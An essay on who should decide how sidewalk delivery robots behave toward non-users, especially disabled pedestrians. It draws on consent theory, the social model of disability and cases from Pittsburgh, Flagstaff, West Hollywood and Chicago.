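# Whose preferences should govern robot behaviour in shared public spaces

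## Who uses a robot, and who merely meets it

A sidewalk delivery robot is a small wheeled machine that carries food, groceries or parcels along footpaths. It mostly steers itself, supervised by the company that deploys it, called the operator. One of the better-known models, run by Starship Technologies, measures about 55 by 57 by 68 centimetres, according to *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024). Some delivery robots are larger, and some laws allow for them. Pennsylvania classes delivery robots as pedestrians and lets them weigh up to 500 pounds empty and travel at up to 12 miles per hour. Other robots mop airports and patrol car parks. Each of these robots does a job for someone, in a space shared with many people who are not involved in that job.

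In a typical delivery, a customer orders lunch through an app, a restaurant worker puts the bag into the robot, and the robot sets off along a sidewalk between shopfronts and parked cars. The customer wants the food soon and cheaply. The restaurant hopes to meet demand for deliveries at a lower cost, which is the appeal the New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center describes. The operator wants many deliveries and no accidents. The city has to keep the sidewalk usable, but it also wants the business. The City of Boston's *Sidewalk delivery robots* page praises delivered pizza for its convenience and for supporting local business. Two friends walking side by side drop briefly into single file to pass the robot and carry on talking. A man in a power wheelchair is behind them. He cannot roll off the curb, and the nearest curb ramp (a slope between sidewalk and road) is back at the corner.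 If the robot stops in the middle of the path, he has to turn back or wait for it to move.

### People who happen to be there

The two friends and the man in the wheelchair are non-users. The robot affects them, but they don't own or operate it and didn't order anything from it. Han and colleagues expect most of the people a sidewalk robot meets to be non-users. Researchers in human-robot interaction (HRI) had mostly studied people in laboratories. In *The Forgotten in HRI*, a call for papers for a workshop that used delivery robots as its main example, Rosenthal-von der Pütten (2020) asked the field to look at "incidentally copresent persons" (InCoPs), who happen to be near a robot, unlike users, who deliberately seek the interaction.

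Non-users are involved with robots in different ways. In *Beyond the User*, Dobrosovestnova, Babel and Pelikan (2025) sort people by whether they encounter a robot through a service, on the street or as a matter of public concern. A restaurant worker who loads the bag meets the robot through the service, and a pedestrian meets it on the street. A resident who writes to the council about it is involved through public concern and may never have met it.

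In *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti used video recordings to show that people mostly respond to a robot fleetingly or virtually ignore it, in effect granting it passage. This still takes some effort, which Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) call accommodation work in *Walking with Robots*. They describe how people clear space for robots and adapt to their movement, even though companies present the machines as fully autonomous. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) describes bystanders as people who could help a robot when it is uncertain what to do.

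Walking round a robot takes only a second for someone who can step sideways, but not everyone can. Haben Girma, a deafblind writer who walks with a guide dog, met a Starship robot in Mountain View, California, that stopped about a foot from her dog's nose and stayed there. In *The robots occupying our sidewalks*, Girma (2020) writes that she waited for it to back away and then walked round it, which she could do because she has full mobility. In Pittsburgh in 2019, a wheelchair user in the road found a robot on the curb ramp she needed. Whether it is safe for a robot to stop depends on what the other person can do next, though a designer may well regard stopping as the safe choice.

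### Preferences, interests and rights

People often use "preferences" to mean preferences, interests or rights. A preference is what someone would choose, or says she would choose. An interest is whatever makes her life go better or worse, whether or not she has an opinion about it. For example, a two-year-old has a strong interest in not being run over by a delivery robot, even though she has no opinion about delivery robots. A right is a claim that others have a duty to honour, even when most people would rather it were ignored, or when ignoring it would produce a little more benefit overall.

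The man in the wheelchair might have a preference, an interest and a right that conflict. He may like ordering by robot because it spares him a bad journey, but he also has an interest in a clear path. In the United States he has a legal claim to one, since regulations require sidewalks to be accessible to people who use mobility devices, as Han and colleagues note. A survey can measure his preference, but to establish his interest, somebody has to look at what happens to him when robots arrive, and no survey result, however lopsided, cancels his right.

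### Consent in a place people must use

The customer gives actual consent by opening the app, accepting the terms and ordering. An operator cannot get such consent from everyone on the robot's route, and few pedestrians would want to be stopped and asked.

Walking down a street where robots run does not amount to agreeing to them. The case for treating it as agreement rests on tacit consent, which is consent that others infer from conduct. Locke argued in *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly agrees to obey its laws for as long as he does so, even if he is only "travelling freely on the highway". But his argument concerns obedience to public laws, and does not extend to whatever a private company sends along the highway. Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, objected that implied consent exists only "where a man imagines,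 that the matter depends on his choice". Otherwise, he wrote, a man carried aboard a ship asleep would consent to the captain's rule by staying on board, even though he could leave only by leaping into the ocean. A person who needs medicine and has only one route to the pharmacy is in a milder version of that position, and has not chosen the robots along the way.

If robots make a neighbourhood more convenient, perhaps everyone who gains should put up with some of the bother, even without having consented to it. Philosophers call this principle fair play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* sets out Robert Nozick's objection. Suppose your neighbours start a public entertainment system, you sometimes enjoy what you overhear, and one day they tell you that it is your turn to run it. Nozick thought you owed them nothing. George Klosko, who defends fair play, replies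 that a duty arises only when the goods are worth the recipients' effort, are close to indispensable, and come with a fair spread of benefits and burdens. Delivered lunches are not indispensable for most people, and the burdens of robot delivery fall very unevenly.

That leaves representative consent, where somebody with authority agrees on others' behalf. Locke allowed it for taxes, which the people could approve "by themselves, or their deputies". The Mountain View City Council gave this kind of consent on 5 May 2020, when it voted to allow Starship's robots on city streets. Representative consent can cover a whole street at once, which the other forms cannot. But a council can agree to burdens that fall on few of its voters, and children and visitors have no vote.

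### The kerb and the ramp

The medical model of disability explains disadvantage by the state of a person's body or mind, while the social model explains it by a relation between the person and surroundings that other people have built and organised. If a man in a wheelchair cannot get past a kerb, someone using the medical model might point to his legs, and someone using the social model might point to the kerb.

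The social model of disability came out of British activism. Baldwinson (2019), in *UPIAS*, traces the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation to a letter that Paul Hunt published in *The Guardian* in 1972, calling for an organisation controlled by disabled people themselves. Mike Oliver coined the term "social model" in 1983, but the idea already appears in *Fundamental Principles of Disability* (1976), the record of a November 1975 meeting between the Union and the Disability Alliance. In it, the Union distinguished impairment, a fact about the body, from disability, which society imposes on top of impairment by excluding people. The two organisations also agreed that disabled people should take control of their own lives and that professionals who want to help must promote that control.

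The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* surveys criticisms of strong versions of the social model of disability. Some critics hold that these versions understate the disadvantages of impairment itself, since a person with chronic pain would still be in pain in a city with perfect ramps. Identifying the cause of a disadvantage also does not settle the remedy. People can agree that a kerb is the obstacle and still disagree about who should pay to lower it. The model still applies fairly directly to robots, because a robot standing on a ramp becomes part of the surroundings and can block the access the ramp provided.

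The ramp is also the standard example of universal design. Girma recounts that disabled activists protested against inaccessible sidewalks in the 1960s and 1970s, and later used the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) to compel cities to install ramps. Parents with strollers, children on skateboards and robots now use them too. *The Principles of Universal Design* (Connell, Jones and colleagues, 1997), from a research centre at North Carolina State University, defines universal design as making products and environments usable by all people, as far as possible, without adaptation or specialised design. The right-hand column below applies each of its seven principles to a sidewalk with robots, which the 1997 text does not discuss.

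| Principle | What it means | On a sidewalk with robots |
|---|---|---|
| Equitable use | People with diverse abilities can use the design, by the same means where possible | A wheelchair user passes the robot on the path, without a detour |
| Flexibility in use | The design suits a range of preferences, abilities and paces | The robot allows for a slow walker |
| Simple and intuitive use | People understand it whatever their experience, language or concentration | Someone who has never seen a robot can tell where it is going |
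| Perceptible information | Information reaches people whatever their senses or the conditions | The robot signals by sound as well as light |
| Tolerance for error | Accidents and unintended actions do little harm | A child who runs into its path comes away unhurt |
| Low physical effort | Use causes little fatigue | Nobody has to climb a kerb to get round it |
| Size and space for approach and use | There is room for any body size, posture or mobility | A wheelchair fits beside the robot |

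Connell and colleagues refer throughout to "users", which is awkward for people who never use the robot. Their principles are still easy enough to apply if we treat the sidewalk as the designed thing and the robot as part of it, because the man in the wheelchair is a user of the sidewalk.

Individual adjustment starts from a particular person's difficulty, as when staff at a shop with a step bring out a portable ramp for a customer who rings the bell. The legal term is "reasonable adjustments" in the UK and "reasonable modifications" in the US. A curb ramp, by contrast, is already in place, so nobody has to ask for it. A robot on the street meets a stranger for a few seconds, so either the operator has provided for that stranger in advance or the robot has to recognise what she needs and change its behaviour on the spot.

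Delivery robots and wheelchair users both need sidewalk ramps, but they may get in each other's way when they need the same ramp at once. Coco, a delivery company based in the Venice district of Los Angeles, found that missing ramps on Abbot Kinney Boulevard had turned some blocks into "islands" for wheelchairs, strollers and its own robots. The city added three ramps after Coco approached the local council office, according to HOT 105's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*

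### Goals, weights and prohibitions

A robot acts well or badly only by some standard, and somebody has to write that standard down. Value specification means choosing what the standard contains, namely the goals the robot pursues, the weights it gives competing considerations, and the prohibitions it must respect.

Suppose the robot and the man in the wheelchair meet where the path is too narrow for both. If the robot holds its course, he has to back up to a driveway, which takes him 40 seconds. If the robot reverses, the customer's lunch arrives 60 seconds late. A weighted objective multiplies each person's delay by a weight, adds up the results, and picks the action with the lowest total. With equal weights, the robot holds its course because 40 is less than 60. If the man's delay counts double, the total for holding course rises to 80, so the robot reverses. But if the robot is also carrying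 a second customer's lunch, the total for reversing rises to 120, and the man has to back up again.

The figures are invented, but in general, enough small gains to other people can outweigh almost any fixed weight on one person's loss. A hard constraint such as "never make a wheelchair user back up" prevents this, however many people are waiting for lunch. But constraints can also turn a robot into an obstacle. Brown and colleagues describe robots that freeze in crowds because they cannot predict a path that avoids coming too close to someone.

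Engineers write many of these rules. Brown and colleagues report that designers of robot navigation aim for a safe and comfortable distance, movement that people can read, politeness, and some anticipation of what others will do. The distance people find comfortable varies with situation, culture and personality, so someone has to choose whose comfort sets the number. Legislators can limit speed or weight, and operators may voluntarily add prohibitions, which they can also drop. KIRO 7 reports that David Rodriguez, co-founder of Robot.com (formerly Kiwibot), believes robots should stay off any sidewalk too narrow for them to pass a wheelchair user.

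### Four answers to who should decide

The simplest arrangement leaves the choice to the customer and the operator, within the law. They pay for the service, and the operator knows best what its machines can do. Cities already let people drive vans and ride bicycles past strangers without consulting them, and if most encounters with robots are as slight as Pelikan and colleagues found, bargaining over each would cause more trouble than it prevented. But this arrangement depends heavily on the law being adequate. The New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center finds no uniform policies on delivery robots and their use of sidewalks. It also records an October 2025 collision with a delivery robot in a Jersey City bike lane that left a cyclist with a concussion and a broken collarbone.

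Sidewalks are public, so perhaps a majority of the public should decide how robots behave on them. Everyone would count equally, a company with a large fleet would get no extra say, and the losing side could campaign to reverse the result. Philbrick's *Robots rolling by transportation equity concerns* cites research in San José in which more than 70% of respondents would consider using robot delivery. The figure seems to come from *Robots Among Us*, for which graduate students did observations, street surveys and interviews in autumn 2021, and the city and Kiwibot gave logistical support. But the figure measures willingness to be a customer, and someone can be glad to order from a robot and still dislike meeting one. A person who steps aside easily also has little reason to think about people who cannot.

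Another view gives priority to the people who bear the worst consequences. A thousand customers may each save a minute while one person is stranded in traffic, and the total time saved doesn't show that harm. People who live with a barrier also tend to know things about it that others miss. But it is hard to work out what priority requires, because disabled people have different views and many are customers, or would like to be. Girma hoped that no-contact delivery would help blind people during the pandemic, but Starship's app didn't work with her phone's screen reader. *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Coco's robots now share the obstacles they detect with BlindSquare, an app for blind people. A blind pedestrian may therefore benefit from a fleet that only gets in a wheelchair user's way.

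Disabled people have also disagreed about who may speak for them. At the 1975 meeting, the Union accused the Alliance of organising experts to speak for disabled people. Charles Taylor of the National Federation of the Blind described his organisation as one "of blind people and not for blind people" and saw no contradiction in belonging to the Alliance.

Public authorities, acting under accessibility law, could decide instead. The best reasons are that a right should hold even when its holder is outnumbered, and that no pedestrian can negotiate with every operator whose robots use her street. An authority can bind all the operators at once, before their robots arrive. An article in the Canadian magazine *Policy Options* urges municipalities to do the research and inclusive planning before robots spread more widely. But as Girma cautions, the ADA's promise of equality depends on enforcement.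 A city could also set only some of the rules itself, for example by forbidding robots to stop on curb ramps and letting the operator set the weights for whatever the prohibition does not cover.

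## Pittsburgh and Flagstaff: delivery robots meet passers-by

### The ramp on Forbes Avenue

Emily Ackerman, the wheelchair user who found a robot on her curb ramp in 2019, was a doctoral student in chemical engineering at the University of Pittsburgh. Starship was testing a food delivery service there with Sodexo, the university's caterer. Ackerman had noticed the robots over the summer, when a handler usually walked a few feet behind. By October the handlers had gone. She found no press release or public notice explaining what the robots were or how to behave around them. TribLive reports that a neighbourhood group, the Oakland Planning and Development Corporation, had hosted a meeting in August where residents could raise concerns with Starship's staff, but the group had no responsibility for the robots.

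On 21 October Ackerman was waiting in her power wheelchair to cross Forbes Avenue, a busy four-lane street. A crowd blocked her view of the road. When the others set off, she followed, and only then saw a robot on the kerb ramp opposite. She assumed it would move before she got there, but when she arrived it was still on the ramp, about three inches from the edge, and the walk signal was ending. She thought of going back, but in her panic didn't think of another ramp just around the corner. Instead she drove up the kerb beside the ramp, which jolted her painfully and could have left her stuck halfway. When she turned round, the robot had not moved. Her fullest account is in *Accessibility and The Crowded Sidewalk* (Bennett, Ackerman and colleagues, 2021).

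The robot was probably waiting to cross the other way. FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot* reports that Starship's robots apparently waited on the ramp until they could cross. This is cautious around cars, but the ramp was also the only easy way out of the road for anyone on wheels, and a person waiting there would have stepped aside. Earlier that month another wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, said a Starship robot had blocked her on a sidewalk, according to The Spoon.

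Ackerman posted a thread of angry tweets, and the university and Starship took the robots off the streets, but they were back four days later. In *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*, Kingson (2021) relays a report that Starship "tweaked its software" before tests resumed and that the service was running by January. An outsider can't tell from that phrase whether the robots had stopped waiting on ramps. The pandemic then ended the deliveries.

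By Ackerman's account, Starship first apologised for a bug. The next day it retracted the apology and said it was happy to see that she had got around the robot. Starship had at first accepted that a robot on a ramp is a fault, but then treated her escape as evidence that there was nothing to fix. Many people online took the second view, and were ruder about it. They pointed out that no car had hit her, though she had never said that anything had. They also accused her of ruining a good thing for everyone else and told her to come back when she was in hospital. She began to doubt herself and felt unsafe on her own campus.

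In *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot*, an article from that November, Ackerman argues that users, and bystanders like her, should not have to explain what is wrong with a design to get it changed. She also writes that a solution is not enough if it works for most people at someone else's expense. That is close to an argument for a hard constraint over a weighted objective.

Six months after that article, Haben Girma set up a standoff with a robot in Mountain View to find out how the robots would react to disabled pedestrians. While a companion filmed, Girma and her guide dog, Mylo, overtook a robot, went on for about ten feet, and turned to face it. She knew it was close because she felt the dog tense through his harness. A flashing light or a beep would have been little use to her. The robot stood still and left her to make the next move, as the one on Forbes Avenue had done with the person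 in front of it, though one trial cannot establish how the robots usually behaved.

### A robot becomes a pedestrian

When Pennsylvania's legislators debated delivery robots in 2020, Representative Innamorato cited Ackerman's case at a hearing and asked what the robots would mean for disabled people. According to Bennett and colleagues, the industry's representative and the chairman had already heard of the case. She was told that the state hoped local authorities would ask operators for plans to keep accessible areas clear.

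The bill became law as Act 106 on 1 November 2020. Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pennsylvania legalizes autonomous delivery robots, classifies them as pedestrians* reports that it passed mainly on party lines and without the governor's signature. It also reports that Amazon and FedEx had pushed for laws of this kind, while accessibility advocates and the Teamsters union opposed them. The act changed the definition of "pedestrian" in the state's vehicle code to mean a person on foot, a disabled person in a wheelchair or similar device, or a personal delivery device, according to *Personal Delivery Devices and Making Editorial Changes* (2021), a bulletin from PennDOT, the state transport department.

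Bennett and colleagues take this to mean that a robot's operator could sue a property owner over an impassable sidewalk. The operating rules contain nothing about lawsuits and use the classification to apply pedestrian traffic rules to robots, with some exceptions. Section 8516, in Counsel Stack's edition, allows robots to travel at 12 miles per hour in pedestrian areas and 25 on roads and shoulders. The weight limit is 550 pounds without cargo, though some accounts give 500, and under Justia's *Section 8518* (2020) a robot may be up to 32 inches wide, 42 long and 72 high. These limits are far above what a Starship robot needs. Policy Options cites crash tests in which a 60-kilogram robot at 11 kilometres per hour could cause severe injuries, especially to children. A robot at Pennsylvania's maximum weight and sidewalk speed would have about thirteen times as much kinetic energy.

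The statute requires operators to "yield the right-of-way, or safely navigate around" pedestrians and cyclists in a pedestrian area. PennDOT's guidance for operators, *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*, omits the second option and says only that robots must yield. Under the statute's wording, an operator can comply by steering past someone who would have preferred the robot to stop. Neither version clearly covers a robot that is already standing still, and section 8516 doesn't mention curb ramps or specify where a robot may wait. The Virginia General Assembly addressed this by forbidding delivery robots to block any public right-of-way, and a bill before the Kentucky General Assembly (2026) would forbid them to interfere unreasonably with pedestrians.

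When a company first deploys robots, a human operator must stay within 30 feet of the robot and keep it in sight. This phase normally lasts 90 to 180 days, after which remote monitoring is enough. The department can waive the first phase for a company that certifies that it has operated safely elsewhere.

State law also overrides most local rules on the robots, which is known as preemption. Justia's *Section 8513* (2020) gives the transport department "general and sole regulatory authority" over them, except for what the section on local regulation allows. That section, number 8517 in FindLaw's edition, lets a municipality open some roads with speed limits above 25 and up to 35 miles per hour to robots. A municipality can also ban robots from a particular road or sidewalk if it decides, after consulting the operator, that they would be a hazard there. Otherwise it "may not regulate the operation"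 of a robot. The operator must give 30 days' notice before starting in a town.

Pittsburgh could close Forbes Avenue to robots as a hazard, so Bennett and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that cities have no recourse against the state's policy. On a plain reading of the act, though, the city could not let robots run there on condition that they wait beside the ramp or travel at half the speed. Pennsylvania cities therefore cannot take the middle course of setting a few prohibitions and leaving the rest to the operator. The answer Innamorato received at the hearing relied on local authorities to protect access, but the act left them very little power to do so. It also requires a city to consult the company before a ban, but does not require anyone to consult disabled residents before the robots arrive.

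Other places left more to local government. The North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 20-175.17. Local regulation* (2020) lets a local government prohibit delivery robots whenever it decides that safety on its streets and sidewalks requires it. Toronto's city council banned them from sidewalks and bike lanes in December 2021, after its accessibility committee raised safety concerns. The ban ended the company Tiny Mile's plan to run 200 robots there. In March 2025 Pennsylvania authorised Tiny Mile to operate in Philadelphia.

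### The view from city hall and from the sidewalk

For their 2021 paper, Bennett and colleagues interviewed 24 people about micromobility, which includes shared bikes and scooters as well as delivery robots. They recruited seven disabled people who regularly encountered these vehicles, eight activists, seven government workers, six company employees, five people who charged or repaired the vehicles, and five riders. Some people belonged to more than one group. Two of the six authors, including Ackerman, are disabled and had campaigned on the issue, so the paper is partly an argument by people with a stake in the dispute. It is good evidence of how decisions were made and how people experienced them, but it was not meant to measure how often robots block anyone.

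The plans tended to address accessibility last. In Pittsburgh, a city employee said that a rental scooter company could start with its standard vehicle, and that an advisory group, which had not yet been set up, would suggest accessibility improvements during a 24-month pilot. Officials had thought about where scooters would park but had made no comparable plans for the robots. A company engineer said her job was to make things work and that she was "not involved in how [micromobility vehicles] are used".

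One company strategist, Maxine (a pseudonym), defended launching early by arguing that cities would never build adequate infrastructure if companies waited for it, and that an imperfect launch at least gets people talking. Los Angeles did add ramps after Coco asked for them, which gives her argument some support. But the people put at risk in the meantime are mostly not the ones who chose to launch early. In Seattle, a rider left a rental bike on a ramp at about 11 pm while Lydia, a wheelchair user, watched from the opposite corner. She had to use the adjacent ramp, which put her in the part of the street where cars had a green light. Lydia could see who was responsible, but Bennett and colleagues worry that a robot may have less direct oversight because it has no rider.

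For *Sharing the Sidewalk* (2023), Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues observed robots during a pilot on Pittsburgh's public sidewalks, when most deployments were still on campuses, and briefly interviewed residents they met in the street. Brown and colleagues cite the study for the many fleeting interactions a robot has on a single trip. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (Cheon and Shin, 2025) lists distraction, obstruction and accessibility among the problems the study found, but doesn't say how many disabled people the researchers saw or spoke to. Still, accessibility came up again in a second Pittsburgh pilot, through people other than Ackerman, which makes it harder to treat Forbes Avenue as an isolated incident.

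### Timing near-misses in Flagstaff

Northern Arizona University in Flagstaff took on 30 Starship robots in March 2019. Two and a half years later, a team there tried to measure how close robots and people came to colliding, for *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists* (Gehrke, Russo and colleagues, 2022). They fixed cameras about ten feet above the ground at ten busy places on campus, recorded for five days, and reviewed 187 hours of video from times when students were changing classes or ordering meals.

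Crashes are too rare to study in five days. Traffic engineers often get round this with post-encroachment time (PET), which is the gap between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there:

PET = t₂ − t₁

Here t₁ is when the first of the two leaves the place where their paths cross, and t₂ is when the second reaches it. If a robot clears the spot and a student steps onto it 1.2 seconds later, the PET is 1.2 seconds. Gehrke and colleagues classed a PET of up to 1.5 seconds as a dangerous conflict, above 1.5 and up to 3 seconds as moderate, and above 3 and up to 5 seconds as normal. They describe these thresholds as somewhat arbitrary. They excluded longer gaps and encounters that people had started on purpose. Two researchers looked for encounters at each site. When their timings differed by less than a second, the lower one was kept, which will have shifted a few cases towards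 "dangerous".

That left 201 encounters, of which 192 involved pedestrians or cyclists:

| Pedestrians and cyclists | Robot reached the spot first | Person reached the spot first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (up to 1.5 s) | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Moderate (over 1.5 s, up to 3 s) | 45 | 21 | 66 |
| Normal (over 3 s, up to 5 s) | 34 | 52 | 86 |

Policy Options gives 60 moderate cases instead of 66, and says that the robots were mostly to blame. The counts give that claim some support, since robots reached the spot first in 57% of all encounters but in 75% of the dangerous ones (30 of 40). The researchers also fitted an ordered logistic regression, a model for ranked outcomes. Its coefficient for "robot first" is 1.75, which means the odds of a more severe encounter were about 5.8 times (e^1.75) as high when the robot got there first, holding the other variables in the model constant. The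 95% interval is wide, from roughly 2.7 to 13. The odds were half as high when the robot and the person met head-on, presumably because people could see the robot coming.

But a robot that gets there first is not necessarily at fault. It may have cut across a student's path, or it may have been travelling in a straight line when a student walked past just behind it. In the 28 dangerous encounters where the robot reached the spot before the pedestrian, 14 of the pedestrians took no evasive action. Some may not have seen the robot, while others may have judged correctly that it would be out of the way in time. In the ten where the pedestrian arrived first, every pedestrian swerved. Northern Arizona University's *Got robot delivery?* describes the twelve encounters with a PET of zero as collisions. The study itself is less definite, because a zero could also mean that part of someone's body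 was directly above the robot. The 40 "near-misses" are therefore very short gaps, some of them frightening and some perhaps not even noticed.

The danger to pedestrians seems to have depended a good deal on where the robots ran. The team counted 55 encounters with pedestrians at a spot where three paths joined the main one, and 14 of them were dangerous. A much busier stretch, over 19 feet wide and with no side paths, had no dangerous encounters. Gehrke and colleagues recommend wide routes with few crossings. Starship's robots chirp when they get close to someone, but the team points out that the chirp may come too late for a wheelchair user moving faster than walking pace.

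The method would probably have missed what happened to Ackerman, because it counts an encounter only when two paths cross within about five seconds. If a robot sits on a ramp for half a minute and a wheelchair user climbs the kerb next to it, or gives up and turns back, their paths never cross, so the coders have nothing to time. The study measures the danger of moving robots but not obstruction, which was the complaint in Pittsburgh.

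The same report includes a survey in which people at the university watched filmed encounters and rated how comfortable they would be in them. Frequent customers of the delivery service tended to be more comfortable dodging a robot, while people who had already changed their paths because of robots tended to be less comfortable. The survey used a convenience sample, and frequent customers may have ordered because they already liked the robots. Even so, an operator that surveys only its customers is likely to underestimate how much the robots bother people.

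### Who makes way

All of this depends on people getting out of the way, which is what Brown and colleagues mean by accommodation work. In the most striking example they recount, Dobrosovestnova and other researchers watched passers-by in Tallinn, Estonia, free delivery robots stuck in the snow early in a rollout. The researchers thought the robots' cuteness encouraged people to help. A small push takes little effort and may even be pleasant to give, but it is also unpaid work for a delivery company. Later discussion of the Tallinn helpers has left room for seeing their help either way.

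Most accommodation work is more routine than that. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), EunJeong Cheon and Do Yeon Shin spent two weeks walking alongside delivery robots in two districts of Seoul, where the robots had been running for over a year and were no longer a novelty. People consistently gave way to the robots, which rarely yielded and instead sounded a car horn or played a polite female voice that said, "Hello, I'm delivering. Let me pass by." In the more crowded district, hardly anyone was looking down, and many people dodged the robots, which were about knee-high, only at the last moment. Cheon and Shin call this pattern "robot privilege". They also found that, although people treated the robots as if they were getting about on their own, employees in casual clothes and face masks were following them with controllers, ready to step in. The employees hid when customers came to collect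 their deliveries.

Brown and colleagues filmed six hours of video of two kinds of cleaning robot at a large European airport. They trace the robots' troubles to three things that people on foot work out without thinking: where someone is going, who they are with, and what they are doing in that spot. They also discuss the "halting problem", in which a machine stops abruptly, the people around it stop too, and nobody knows who should go first. Stopping prevents a collision but leaves everyone else to work out what to do next. This is briefly awkward for airport passengers, but Ackerman faced the same problem when the lights were about to change.

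Some designers want to seek help from passers-by more deliberately. For *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, researchers spent nine days in three places with what looked like a delivery robot, which they secretly controlled by remote. They staged moments in which it got stuck at something ambiguous, such as a puddle covered in leaves. A pair of binocular-style scopes then flipped open, and anyone curious could bend down, look at what was confusing the robot, and tell it what to do. The researchers wanted to invite help without making anyone feel obliged to give it. Most people walked past in the first days, and the team added a waving flagpole and later a two-note beep. This form of the invitation excludes people who cannot see, bend or speak.

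A weakness of the term "accommodation work" is that it covers both the person in Tallinn who stops to push a robot and the person in Pittsburgh who climbs a kerb in a wheelchair. The person in Tallinn can walk on, but the wheelchair user accommodates the robot because she has no safe alternative. The robot's record can look excellent in either case, since nobody was hit. If a robot's smooth passage depends on other people moving, its route is safe only if the least mobile person on it can get out of the way safely, which a count of collisions doesn't measure.

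### How many disabled people the researchers saw

These studies appear to record very few disabled people's encounters with delivery robots. Gehrke and colleagues sorted people into pedestrians, cyclists and others, such as e-scooter riders, and did not count disabled people separately. Cheon and Shin did more than 30 interviews with people who regularly shared space with the robots. They chose them mainly for their jobs, such as couriers, sanitation workers and building managers, and also included some residents. Brown and colleagues filmed whoever happened to pass. Bennett and colleagues sought out disabled people, but they mostly described bikes and scooters, and the only robot encounter the paper describes in detail is Ackerman's own.

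Longer filming would not easily fix this. If one pedestrian in a hundred on the Flagstaff campus used a wheelchair, the team could expect one or two of the 169 encounters with pedestrians to involve a wheelchair user, far too few to estimate the risk. Recording thirty such encounters would take about eighteen times as much video. Even then, the video would miss anyone who had started taking another route to avoid the robots.

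The studies can therefore support conclusions only about people who walk, and in Flagstaff mostly young ones. In the studies, these people usually coped with little inconvenience. The findings don't show how wheelchair users or blind people would fare, and Ackerman's case doesn't show how often robots trap someone in the road, which no one has measured. But a city or an operator may not need to know the rate before it acts. One well-described case is enough to establish that a robot waiting on a ramp can leave a person in traffic, and having it wait a few feet to the side would probably cost very little. The rate matters more when a rule is expensive, and for such rules researchers have to seek out disabled people, as a Carnegie Mellon team later did when it interviewed wheelchair users about encounters they had only imagined.

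## Los Angeles and Chicago: delivery robots at scale

### A robot that was trying to yield

On 12 September 2025 Mark Chaney, a therapist with cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter home through West Hollywood, a small city next to Los Angeles. A Serve Robotics delivery robot kept getting in his way, so he filmed it. In the video the robot repeatedly swerves into the scooter's path and brakes, and the scooter runs into it. The video had more than 26 million views within two weeks, according to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025).

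Chaney said the robot's movements seemed intentional, because it blocked him wherever he steered and finally crossed the sidewalk to cut him off. Serve said the robot had been trying to get out of his way, but its system for predicting where pedestrians will go, and yielding to them, had "caused the robot to impede their way". The robot then sensed someone very close and came to a full stop, which Serve calls its fail-safe state, just as Chaney was speeding up to get past. Chaney said the robot then backed into him, according to Fox Business' *Man with cerebral palsy films delivery robot colliding with mobility scooter*. Serve denies that the robot reversed, according to a summary in Particle.news' *Viral West Hollywood Delivery-Bot Collision With Man Using Mobility Scooter*. Chaney said his chair had been malfunctioning since the collision.

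Two people who meet head-on in a corridor sometimes dodge the same way twice before they sort it out. A mobility scooter can't step sideways, and it needs some distance to stop. So when the robot stood still as a last resort, the person least able to get out of the way had to resolve the encounter, as on Forbes Avenue.

Serve Robotics' published commitments offer pedestrians about as much as they could ask for. The company promises that its robots can recognise wheelchairs, strollers and people with mobility aids, and will give way to them or leave the sidewalk altogether, so that nobody has to make room. As written, this is a hard constraint in Chaney's favour. But it does little for a scooter user if the robot misjudges where he is heading, as this one did.

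The online reaction was similar to the reaction to Ackerman, but far larger. Some commenters declared themselves "team robot", others accused Chaney of staging the collision for money, and he received death threats. He said he wasn't looking to sue anyone, and asked Serve to set up an accessibility council. Serve has pledged to do so, according to Particle.news.

West Hollywood's officials had already worried about this kind of encounter. According to WEHOonline (2024), the city began in 2020 with a three-month pilot of three robots, allowed out only in the daytime with a human chaperone, and in 2021 it barred robots from substandard sidewalks. In February 2024 the city's transport commissioners discussed the pilot's results, and their minutes record concerns about disabled people sharing sidewalks with the robots, but no public comment (West Hollywood Transportation & Mobility Commission,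 2024). Three months after the collision, the council's agenda listed an ordinance regulating the robots for adoption (City of West Hollywood, 2025). The operators' new contract adds penalties for breaching disability access rules and for straying outside permitted areas.

### Chicago's pilot

Chicago allowed delivery robots on a trial basis. In July 2022 Mayor Lori Lightfoot introduced an ordinance to let them use sidewalks and crosswalks within set zones, under a licence called an Emerging Business Permit. *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Introduced to City Council* (Chicago Mayor's Press Office, 2022) describes such permits as non-renewable and lasting two years. Transport commissioner Gia Biagi wanted to find out whether robots could replace car trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users".

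The City Council approved the pilot that year. Coco received its licence in November 2024 and Serve launched in September 2025, according to CBS News. Serve Robotics announced that it was starting in 14 neighbourhoods with over 100 restaurants. In May 2025, before Serve launched, the city proposed renewing Coco's permit. As McDevitt reported in *The Daily Line*, a city spokesperson said the extension would give the company and the city more time to test the viability of Coco's business. The same proposal would let the robots carry third-party advertisements. Biagi's question was whether the robots could operate without getting in people's way, and Coco's business could prove viable even if they do get in the way.

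Josh Robertson, a Lincoln Park resident, found the robots futuristic until his family first had to step out of the way of one. He started a petition to pause the programme until the city had released its findings on safety and disability access, held a public hearing and set clear rules. By 8 December 2025, more than 2,350 people had signed and over 350 had submitted incident reports, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). By mid-February, the campaign's site, *Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots*, showed more than 3,600 signatures from over 55 ZIP codes, and Robertson later put the number of incident reports at around 850. People who have had a bad encounter are the most likely to file a report, and the reports don't show how many encounters went well, but they do provide a record of incidents that the companies didn't compile.

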